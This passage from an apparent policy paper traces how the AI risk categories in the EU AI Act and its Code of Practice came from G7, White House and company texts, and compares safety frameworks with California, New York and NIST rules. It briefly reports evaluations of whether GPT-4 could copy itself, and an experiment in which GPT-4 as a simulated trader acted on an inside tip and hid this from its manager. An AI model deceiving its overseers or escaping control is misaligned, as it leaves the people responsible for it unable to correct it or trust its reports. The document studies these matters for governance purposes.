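The draft that representatives of the member states endorsed on 2 February 2024 is even closer to the G7 text. This paragraph, then numbered 60m, had the G7's phrase "devote attention", which became "pay attention" in the final Act. The comma and the "which" missing from the final Act are missing from the draft too. It seems that the late changes were stylistic and that nobody rechecked the list itself.

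The recital's drafters left out the G7 list's mention of non-state actors and its aside about defensive uses. They also added an item at the head of the list, on deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It probably came from the Bletchley Declaration, which has very similar wording and which governments signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit two days after the G7 code came out. If so, the most direct forerunner of the Code's "loss of control" category was a statement by governments, although the companies' item on self-copying models also contributed. The recital begins with a separate list that includes major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal content. Its items resemble the risks that the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires large online platforms to assess, and draw little from the American text.

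Most of the list goes back to one G7 document, and through it to the promise by seven companies, though the phrase "international approaches" could suggest that several governments had studied the dangers separately and reached the same view. The European Commission also helped write the G7 document. According to its *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, it had worked on the code with its G7 partners since announcing the idea in May 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation. Some of the G7's additions may therefore have been the Commission's own. In that case, the EU was copying its own words into the recital, and only the older items came from the companies' promise.

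### From eight risks to four

The Code of Practice gives the list practical force. Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four "specified systemic risks": CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The appendix cites both "international approaches" and recital 110 as sources. These citations are much stronger evidence of the list's origin than the wording alone, which has been thoroughly rewritten. For example, the appendix restores the comma and extends the list of stages to include the release and distribution of a weapon.

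Several of the recital's items became parts of larger categories. Self-replication is now one of the ways loss of control might come about, as is "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", a broader version of the G7's "training other models". Critical infrastructure appears as a possible target under cyber offence. Disinformation has become harmful manipulation, which covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers. Developers fought over that category more than over the other three.

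The items left out of the four risks appear elsewhere in the appendices. Discrimination and privacy are among the examples that a signatory must draw on when it compiles its own list of possible risks. Discriminatory bias is also a possible *source* of systemic risk, as are tool use and the ability to control physical systems. Chain reactions have become a characteristic that makes a risk more likely to count as systemic. A developer has to consider all of these but, unlike with the four, has some discretion over whether they amount to systemic risks of its model.

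Bias was downgraded more than any other risk on the list. In 2023 it was one of five things the companies promised to examine, with the same status as weapons. Two years later, examining weapons risks was compulsory, while bias was left to the developer's judgment. The change could look like a favour to the industry, because tests often find bias but rarely find that a model helps with nuclear weapons. There is also a legal explanation. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models are also biased.

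The Code also adds "significantly" before "lowering the barriers to entry". In the three earlier texts, any lowering of the barrier was a reason for concern. A provider can now argue that its model helps a would-be attacker only a little, and because providers define their own risk tiers under the Code, they have a large say in what counts as significant.

The US government had a similar short list by 2023. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the same day the G7 code came out. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, widely applicable model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. These correspond to three of the Code's four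 specified risks, and none of them concerns bias. The order and the Code also share the phrase "automated vulnerability discovery", whereas recital 110 has only "vulnerability discovery". The shared phrase is weak evidence of copying because it is ordinary language in computer security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, six months before the Commission released the Code.

### Where the categories came from

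OpenAI, one of the seven companies, had published a longer list before the White House did. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, has twelve headings for risks the company explored before releasing the model. All five White House items have a counterpart among them. Cybersecurity has its own heading, while weapons come under "proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons", tool use under "interactions with other systems", self-copying under "potential for risky emergent behaviors", and bias under "harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service".

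The resemblance is close, but it doesn't prove that the White House copied OpenAI. The two texts share no mistakes or long phrases. The system card refers to people who want to "develop, acquire, or disperse" weapons, which differs from the White House's four stages. OpenAI had also tested whether GPT-4 could help with nuclear weapons, which the White House list leaves out without explanation.

Seven of OpenAI's headings have no counterpart in the White House's five items. Two of them, disinformation and privacy, reappeared in the G7 code, but "acceleration" never did. OpenAI used this term mainly for the risk that competition between developers could lower safety standards. It is the only one of the twelve headings that concerns the conduct of AI companies more than the behaviour or effects of a model. The White House was listing things to look for in red-teaming, and questioning a model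 can't reveal whether its developer is in a race, although the omission also suited the seven companies. OpenAI had studied acceleration by asking expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of GPT-4's release would affect its competitors.

OpenAI also drew its categories from earlier sources. For weapons, it adopted NATO's definition of proliferation, which covers attempts by "state or non-state actors" to get nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and refers to the international treaties on them. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023) suggests that no Silicon Valley company had cited this definition in a product launch before. The G7 therefore restored two elements of an arms control definition when it added nuclear weapons and non-state actors seven months later.

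The testers came from outside OpenAI too, and included specialists in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads, as well as Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent about ten hours with the model. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found GPT-4 reduced research time, in some cases by several hours. It was most useful to people without scientific training. It also made mistakes that could have ruined an attempt, and Kahn told Gaulkin that she "didn't think it was that scary". John Burden, a researcher at Cambridge, said he had read policy papers about such dangers as a future threat but had never seen a developer describe what a particular system could do. OpenAI contributed access to an unreleased model and the results of testing it. Outside experts already understood the weapons, but could not have learned what GPT-4 added without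 the company's cooperation.

The item on self-copying models has a similar history. OpenAI traces the idea of self-replication at least to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer in 1988. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, designed and ran the test on GPT-4. It connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then tested whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money and set up more copies. GPT-4 could not do this, but the centre tested versions earlier than the one OpenAI released and could not give the model extra training for the task.

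Developers did influence which dangers were listed together. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts and admitted that its way of finding them favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". A different company, or a consumer organisation with the same access, might have started with fraud or the effects of chatbots on children.

A second list appeared in May 2023, two months before the White House announcement, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper argues that developers should test models for abilities that could cause harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths. It names nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone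 is testing it), and self-proliferation.

Most of the 21 authors worked for frontier developers. Ten were at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. The other eight worked at the universities of Toronto, Oxford, Cambridge and Montreal and at nonprofit organisations, including the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4. Because developers and academics wrote the paper together, it is hard to tell whether the developers came up with a given item or took it from academics.

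The EU Code resembles this paper more than it resembles the White House commitments. The Code lists fourteen model capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk, and eight of the nine abilities in Shevlane and colleagues' table have a clear counterpart there. Some of the wording is the same or nearly so, such as "long-horizon planning" and "weapon acquisition". The Code's list of harmful tendencies also includes "power-seeking" and "colluding" with other AI systems, which Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test for. The paper also covers manipulation, and the Code's term "harmful manipulation" is closer to the paper's language than to "disinformation" in recital 110. So the Code's drafters probably had sources besides the recital. They may not have taken these terms directly from the paper, because the vocabulary was common among AI safety researchers by 2025.

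Shevlane and colleagues excluded structural risks, which depend on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because tests of a model provide less information about them. They also excluded harm from models that do important tasks badly, on the grounds that existing tests already deal with it. These limits are sensible for a paper about new kinds of test. But if a regulator used the same list to decide which risks matter, a public rule could omit a danger because it is hard to find by testing a model, without anyone having judged it unimportant. Recital 110 and the Code's longer lists partly guard against this by including economic security, public health and, in the Code, the concentration of power.

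The developers took most of the individual dangers from other fields. Arms-control bodies had defined the weapons, security specialists had long studied how attackers find and exploit software flaws, and academics had published research on bias in language models. The proposal to check a single general-purpose model for all of these before its release was new in 2023. Developers were prominent in making it, but they worked with academics and nonprofits.

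### Who wrote the White House list

The commitments were the companies' own promises, but the companies may not have drafted them. The White House document does not name a drafter. In a fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the administration said it had "secured" the promises. The headline of Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) describes the administration as their broker. Both words suggest negotiation, but neither shows who wrote the first draft. Axios lists the executives due at the White House that day, including Brad Smith of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but does not report who wrote the text.

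Officials had good reason to ask the companies for help. The White House admitted to Axios that it had no way of knowing whether a given AI product was safe, which its science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, called "a bad place to be in". But officials could have put the list together themselves from the system card, the paper by Shevlane and colleagues and what the government already knew about weapons. An early draft with comments from both sides would show who put it together. Without one, researchers can trace the copying back only to a document that the government published and the companies agreed to.

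Matching words reveal little about why anyone copied. A drafter might repeat the mistake "design acquisition" because a lobbyist recommended the G7 text, because time was short, or because language that other governments had agreed to seemed safest. The drafters of the Code also had a legal reason, since Article 56 of the AI Act calls for codes of practice to take international approaches into account. Shevlane and colleagues did plan to influence regulation, as they urged developers to "educate policymakers and participate in standard-setting discussions". But they also recommended mandatory outside audits and suggested that a regulator's approval might one day be necessary before a risky training run, neither of which a company that wanted weak rules would be likely to request.

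The method is also less likely to detect borrowing when the drafter was careful. If a regulator took a category from a company's policy and rewrote it well, no copied phrase or misplaced comma would remain, so a lack of matching words does not show that a rule was written independently.

Whether a category belongs in the law depends on evidence about the danger. There is a fair amount of evidence for biological and chemical weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose AI systems can give detailed instructions for obtaining and constructing pathogens and toxins and can help correct laboratory errors. Some experts conclude that this makes such weapons somewhat easier to develop than internet access alone does. That evidence would justify the category even if a company's lobbyist had written it. The item on chain reactions entered the recital in the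 same sentence, but it needs its own evidence.

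## Comparing texts: company safety frameworks in codes and statutes

Company safety frameworks set out a fixed procedure for handling dangerous models. The developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, tests for it, and adds safeguards to any model that crosses it. Public rules in Europe and the United States now recommend or require much the same procedure. They share few whole sentences with the company documents, so it is more useful to compare how the rules work: who sets the threshold, who does the testing, who sees the results, and what happens to a developer that breaks its commitments.

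### A threshold from 2023

The first policy of this kind, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect that September, gives an unusually precise definition of one dangerous capability, autonomous replication. This means that a model could gather resources and keep copies of itself running without anyone stepping in to stop it. An appendix lists tasks a model would have to master to do this, and the threshold is a 50% success rate across them. A model meets the threshold even if it needs extra training or better tools, as long as these cost less than 1% of what the company spent on training it.

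A model that crosses the line is classed as ASL-3. Anthropic promised to guard such a model well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal it, and to release it only after thorough testing by experts found no risk of catastrophe. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause training or delay the release. These rules are set beforehand because a company with an expensive new model has a strong motive to decide that it is safe.

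The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and has no threshold for replication. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and the automation of research. None depends on a fixed score on a list of tasks, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) gave part of the reason when it announced the rewrite in February, writing that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high.

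Anthropic developed the procedure with advice from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR writes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept in 2023. At the time, METR was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, which had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic thanks ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" and adds that the policy was written in the spirit of government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US.

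Other developers followed, and in December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies, nine of which had capability thresholds. Most describe their thresholds in words, although xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Companies also use different baselines. OpenAI asks how much its model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's first policy compared its models with the search engines and textbooks available at the time.

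### From London and Seoul to the EU Code

The British government was the first to recommend the procedure in detail. Its paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* came out in late October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's policy and a few days before the summit at Bletchley. In a section on "responsible capability scaling", the paper advises developers to set risk thresholds in advance and decide what they will do at each one. The paper is guidance, so developers don't have to follow it.

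Officials and company staff had evidently been working on the same idea, so the order of publication is poor evidence of who had it first. The government's name for it is very close to "responsible scaling policy", and the dates suggest that the government followed the company, but Anthropic had credited British proposals in its own policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the government, Anthropic welcomed the British position and wrote that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

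The texts agreed on the procedure, but this did not settle how much risk to allow. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of the British guidance with Anthropic's policy by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged that the company's thresholds were probably above the highest level of risk in the paper's reference range. It also objected that some of the thresholds were relative. For example, a tentative threshold for the class above ASL-3 required only that the risk of misuse with AI be roughly equal to the risk without it, so the threshold would allow more risk if the risk of an attack without AI rose.

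In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. METR reports that four more joined later. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models, and faces no penalty if it breaks the pledge. At the time, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had well-known frameworks. Governments therefore helped turn the practice of a few companies into an industry norm before any government made it law.

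The EU Code of Practice is much more detailed. Under its first four commitments, a signatory writes a safety framework, identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each of them, and decides whether they are acceptable. That decision depends on the signatory's systemic risk tiers. Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for each of the four mandatory risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For further risks that the signatory identifies, it may use other criteria, but only if tiers are unsuitable.

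The requirement for an unreached tier ensures that a developer always has a further tier against which to test its next model. Suppose a developer has three tiers for cyber offence and its newest model is at the second. The third tier satisfies the rule for now, but once a model reaches it, the developer has to define a fourth. Anthropic's 2023 policy had the same feature, since the company defined two classes at once and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. This close resemblance is stronger evidence of a link than a shared phrase would be, because it concerns an unusual part of how the scheme works, but it does not prove that the Code's drafters consulted Anthropic's policy.

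Measure 4.1 does not specify how high a tier must be. A developer could set its tier for biological weapons so high that no foreseeable model would reach it. It would then have to explain why such a tier keeps the risk acceptable in its framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted. The framework must also estimate when the developer will exceed the highest tier it has reached so far. Officials can use these estimates to notice a tier that never seems to get any closer.

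If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 bars it from proceeding until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. The developer may also have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. The Code thus turns the central promise of the company frameworks into a condition that a regulator can enforce with fines under the AI Act.

### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. In the act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. This finding is stronger evidence of borrowing than similar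 wording would be, because the legislature identifies the developers' practice and explains why it should become compulsory.

Developers had already put safety frameworks into practice, but they may not have brought the idea to the legislature. A bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025) names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the source of SB 53. All three are advocacy groups that wanted to regulate the developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the act also adopts key elements of a report by a state working group of experts.

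SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The developer sets these thresholds itself, without state approval, but faces civil penalties if it does not follow its framework. It may change the framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

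The law gives developers some reason to write less precisely than they did when their frameworks were voluntary, because it is easier to show that a company has broken exact, demanding thresholds than vague ones. Anthropic now keeps its voluntary and legal commitments separate. Its 2026 policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and the company addresses SB 53's definition in other documents.

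In SB 53, the legislature kept the industry's term but defined it to cover far smaller disasters than Anthropic's original definition did. In 2023 Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Under SB 53, a single incident qualifies if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage.

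The two texts also share an unusual rule. Anthropic's first policy measured danger against what people could already find, but excluded information from other companies' language models. Otherwise, each developer could have excused its own model by pointing to a rival's. SB 53 similarly excuses information that the public can get elsewhere, unless the other source is also a general-purpose AI model. If the legislature took this rule from Anthropic, it borrowed one that is stricter on developers.

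In California, developers assess the risks of their own models. SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of these assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require them to use any. A system card with the right information can serve as the required report, so a company may be able to comply with a document it already produces. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The incident reports and the summaries sent to the office are exempt from California's public records law.

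New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally different from California's SB 53 but came to resemble it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments, effective 1 January 2027, that align it with SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the California law replaced much of the original text, though several of New York's own provisions survived.

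In the New York State Senate's text of the amended act, the duty to publish a framework follows SB 53 almost word for word, including the reference to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". But a Californian framework describes how the developer "approaches" each matter, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. The New York wording should make a vague framework harder to defend.

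A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will carry out the act. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point out that the office can make rules. It might use this power to specify some of what California leaves to developers. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that large developers will pay towards the office's costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* already advises developers to check whether they can use their current frameworks to comply with the new law. In Edelman's theory, such professional advice is how existing company practice becomes the accepted way to obey a law.

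| Text | Who sets the threshold | Who measures | Who sees the results | If the developer breaks its word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside experts | The company, and the public where it publishes | No legal penalty under the policy |
| UK, *Emerging processes*, 2023 | Developer | Developer, preferably with outside evaluators | Whoever the developer informs | Nothing; the paper is guidance |
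| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Developer | Developer | The public, through the published framework and updates | No penalty |
| EU Code, 2025 | Developer, which must justify it | Developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | AI Office in full; the public at most in summary | Possible fines for breaching the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Developer; outside evaluators optional | The public in summary; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use and incidents | Civil penalties |
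| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer | Developer | The public, through the published framework and reports; the state office for required filings | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

In every row, the developer sets the threshold. The public rules differ from the company policies, and from each other, mainly in what the developer must show others and what happens if it fails.

### Thresholds based on computing power

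These duties apply to models that the EU and the two states identify by a figure for the computing power used in training. Neither figure appears to come from a company's safety framework.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations almost certainly comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since SB 53 uses the same number and the same phrase, "integer or floating-point operations". The order is no longer in force, but state law still uses its threshold. New York's original bill also required that the computing for a model had cost more than $100 million, until amendments brought its coverage into line with California's. Neither the order nor SB 53 explains why the threshold is 10^26 rather than a nearby number.

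EU negotiators settled on a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, in December 2023. The experts who chaired drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that this may have been appropriate when the Act passed, because it then applied to a handful of models. They warned that hundreds could exceed it within a few years, and asked the European Commission to update it. Both figures seem intended to single out the largest models of 2023, although the official texts do not name who proposed them.

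Either number could change only through an open decision by a public body. The Commission can amend the European number, and from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the state's definition still fits. The practices the EU Code expects of developers can change without such a decision.

### What the EU Code means by "best practice"

Many of the Code's duties use the word "appropriate", such as the duties to define appropriate tiers and put appropriate safeguards in place. The glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art, or something more innovative. It defines "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers" of systemic-risk models as the best way to assess and reduce those risks "at any given point in time".

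These definitions tie the duty to industry practice as it changes. Suppose that most providers screen requests about dangerous viruses with two filters. A signatory with only one would find it hard to call its safeguard best practice. Two years later, the providers agree that one improved filter works as well as two, and they drop the other. This changes best practice, and therefore one of the recognised ways of meeting the duty, without any decision by the AI Office or any change to the text of the Code. The change might be an improvement, or the second filter might just have been expensive. The definition counts acceptance by providers in either case, and does not include academics, government institutes or the public among those whose acceptance matters.

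The glossary can have the effect that Edelman and colleagues described in American employment law, but no court has to act first, because the rule already refers to industry practice.

Other parts of the Code limit this effect. A practice must still be suitable and necessary, so a signatory cannot defend a useless safeguard merely by showing that its competitors use it. For the most important steps, which are evaluating models, modelling how harm could come about and estimating its likelihood, the methods must be "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". If every provider adopts a better test, that test becomes best practice and the state of the art has to be something better. A university or a government institute can also advance the state of the art without the providers'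 agreement.

In practice, developers will play a large part in deciding what counts as the state of the art, because they have the strongest models, the most computing power and many of the people who design the tests. One of the Code's introductory principles adds to their influence. If a provider shows that a different method is at least as safe and more efficient, signatories recognise that the method advances the state of the art and merits wider adoption. This encourages useful invention, but it also lets a more efficient method count as progress even if it is no safer. Much therefore depends on who checks that the method is as safe as the provider claims. The provider must keep a justification for its choice of method and give it to the AI Office on request, so the office can check the claim, provided it has the staff.

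The Code also incorporates some past practice through its rules on "similarly safe or safer models". A developer can avoid some duties, including the use of independent evaluators, if its new model is no more dangerous than a suitable reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can be a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer must know the reference model well, which is easiest if it built the model itself, so established companies have more references to choose from than newcomers. The benefit is limited because the new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and this excludes most models that would worry a regulator.

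SB 53 is less closely tied to industry practice. A large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the act does not define that term or require the developer to follow any particular practice.

### Duties that went beyond company practice

In July 2025, companies could not have complied with the Code by submitting their existing safety frameworks, as they could have if the Code had simply copied them. CSET concluded that month that the safety chapter set a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices". Henry Papadatos reached a similar view in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), which compares the Code with company frameworks point by point. Papadatos had given feedback on the drafts, which may have inclined him to favor the result, but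 readers can check most of his comparisons against the documents.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks. According to Papadatos, no company's framework dealt with all four comprehensively. Anthropic's did not address manipulation at all, and Meta's left out loss of control. Even in December 2025, METR's table of the dangers in twelve company policies listed manipulation or persuasion for only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Google DeepMind had added "harmful manipulation" in September, two months after the Code came out with a category of the same name. The company may have been following the regulator, or it may have had its own reasons.

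The Code also requires all signatories to apply a safety margin. If a tier begins at a score of 50% and a model scores 46%, the developer cannot assume that the model is safely below the line, because better prompting might have raised the score, the model might improve after the test, or somebody might get around the safeguards. Anthropic's first policy had already included a similar margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" meant to catch dangerous abilities before they fully appeared. In October 2024, before the Code made a margin compulsory, the company admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026).

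The Code's third addition is outside testing. Companies had used outside testers before, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but at their own discretion. The Code normally requires outside testing for each systemic risk, by evaluators who are financially independent of the developer. The evaluators must have adequate resources, enough time (the Code gives 20 working days as an example for most evaluations), and suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so this exception could apply often.

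Perhaps the largest change is that the AI Office sees the test results. It receives the full model report by the time a model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if the developer has provided an interim report and the office accepts that it is acting in good faith. The report must include all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A score alone can be misleading, and an official who reads the examples may notice that a model failed a test only because it refused to answer or because the software broke down.

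CSET and Papadatos compared a new text with existing practice, so their judgments do not show that developers have since done what the Code requires. CSET also regretted how little the public would see under the Code. Papadatos pointed out that the Code does not cover models that companies use only internally. SB 53 partly fills this gap with its reports to the Office of Emergency Services. He also contrasted AI developers' freedom to set their own tiers with the position of aircraft makers, who must meet a limit set by the US Federal Aviation Administration of less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. For a single aircraft in constant flight, that is one accident in about 114,000 years.

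### Borrowed form and added duties

Anthropic writes that the principles behind its policy and others like it helped to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the company frameworks as a foundation for all three. The texts of the rules support these claims on procedure. Influence alone is not regulatory capture, and the duties that the rules add to the company frameworks are evidence against capture. Independent evaluators, safety margins and full reports to a regulator cost money and expose a developer's mistakes, and these burdens fall on the companies whose frameworks the drafters drew on.

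The rules also don't look like the barriers to smaller rivals that Stigler described. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, and the EU Code lets small and medium-sized companies report in less detail. Older companies do have a minor advantage in choosing reference models.

The argument that developers captured their regulators is stronger where the rules leave a decision to the developer. Public authorities adopted the idea of a threshold but let developers set its level, which determines when the expensive safeguards begin. All developers gain from that freedom, but there is a respectable scientific reason for it. Anthropic, which has worked with such thresholds for longer than any other company, could not tell whether its own models had crossed some of them, so a regulator that wrote a number into law in 2025 might well have chosen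 a bad one.

The same difficulty is also a problem for the current rules. The EU Code requires measurable tiers, but Anthropic, which pioneered them, reported seven months after the Code came out that the science of evaluation could not yet give definite answers. Regulators may therefore have borrowed a procedure that works less well than they believed. If so, Anthropic made the same mistake, and it said publicly when the procedure fell short. Its 2026 policy recommends that outside bodies decide which arguments for a model's safety are good enough. That would leave developers with less freedom than the EU Code does, although a company risks little by recommending a rule that nobody has yet proposed to enforce.

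By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the borrowed procedure is not capture. The blank thresholds and the definition of best practice could be a weak form of capture, but only if developers pressed for them to avoid stricter rules, and comparing the final texts cannot show whether they did. Much will also depend on how the AI Office responds when a developer submits a tier that is plainly too high. If it accepts such tiers, developers will be setting the legal limit themselves, but if it makes developers lower them, they will in effect be proposing thresholds for a regulator to approve, much as in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme.

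## Tracing citations: the sources behind NIST's guidance

Unlike most laws and codes, NIST's guidance lists its sources, so readers can see which works the agency's staff consulted. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, has a reference list of 104 entries. The draft guidance on misuse that followed six months later has 111 endnotes.

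### Twelve risks and a rule about evidence

The profile names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation, meaning outputs that are too much alike
- human-AI configuration, which covers people who trust a system too much or too little, or become emotionally attached to it
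- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, such as the use of badly vetted data from a supplier

Weapons and cyber attacks also appear in most frontier safety frameworks, and disinformation overlaps with the manipulation risk in a few. Environmental impacts, intellectual property and human-AI configuration are mostly absent. NIST was writing for a wider audience, such as a hospital that buys a chatbot to summarise patients' records. The hospital has little reason to worry that the chatbot will copy itself to another server, but a false summary could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

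Developers may still have influenced the wider list. NIST cites a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks, written by a DeepMind-led team, that includes environmental harm and harm from the way people interact with chatbots. Google DeepMind left both out of the safety framework it published two years later. Comparing the list only with safety frameworks would therefore miss some of what developers had written about risk.

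President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the profile, and NIST consulted an open online working group. The group covered governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. NIST acknowledges that the profile's suggested actions mainly address these subjects. They are ways of managing risk, so the group's remit does not explain how NIST arrived at the profile's twelve kinds of risk.

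NIST included risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. Loss of control is not on its list, although the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks all covered autonomy in some form by then. NIST would have included loss of control if it had simply copied the companies.

NIST did not apply the rule evenly. Its section on CBRN weapons begins "In the future", and NIST concedes there that some of the abilities it describes are beyond existing tools. The evidence on loss of control was also thin, but the reference list includes an experiment by Apollo Research, a nonprofit, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader, acted on an inside tip and hid this from its manager. NIST could reasonably have found this insufficient, since a simulated trader is very different from a model that people cannot shut down. But the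 same strictness would have made it hard to include biological weapons. The executive order may partly explain the difference, since it named CBRN weapons as a danger, but it also named the evasion of human control.

### Who wrote the works that NIST cites

The table sorts the 104 entries by where their authors worked when they published. "AI developer" here means any company that builds general-purpose or generative models, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Tencent, Adobe and Hugging Face, and subsidiaries such as Google's security firm Mandiant. A report issued by a public body counts as that body's work. The list gives few affiliations, so the classification relies on what is generally known about the authors, and someone else might classify several entries differently.

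| Authors | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 40 | 38% |
| Public bodies, national and international | 17 | 16% |
| AI developers together with outside authors | 16 | 15% |
| AI developers alone | 8 | 8% |
| Nonprofits | 8 | 8% |
| News organisations | 7 | 7% |
| Other companies, a trade association and an independent researcher | 5 | 5% |
| Other mixed teams | 3 | 3% |

AI developers contributed to 24 of the works, a little under a quarter. About half of these involve Google. OpenAI has two entries of its own, the GPT-4 system card and technical report. None of the companies' safety frameworks is on the list, although three were public by the time the profile was published.

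The totals count every entry equally, which is misleading in places. NIST wrote ten of the 17 works by public bodies, and six of those ten are its 2023 framework or parts of it. The list also has errors. It gives Shibani Santurkar, the lead author of a well-known paper on chatbots' opinions, as "Stanford, S.", replacing her surname with the name of her university. It also omits an OpenAI study that NIST links in the text.

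NIST also relies on developers' work more for some risks than for others. For the claim that AI may help people carry out cyber attacks, it cites a report by Google's Project Zero, an article by the security company Palo Alto Networks, and the paper on extreme risks by Shevlane and colleagues, most of whom worked for frontier developers. For human-AI configuration, it relies mostly on university research. The overall share of a quarter therefore understates how much NIST depended on companies for cyber offence, one of the risks that matter most to frontier developers.

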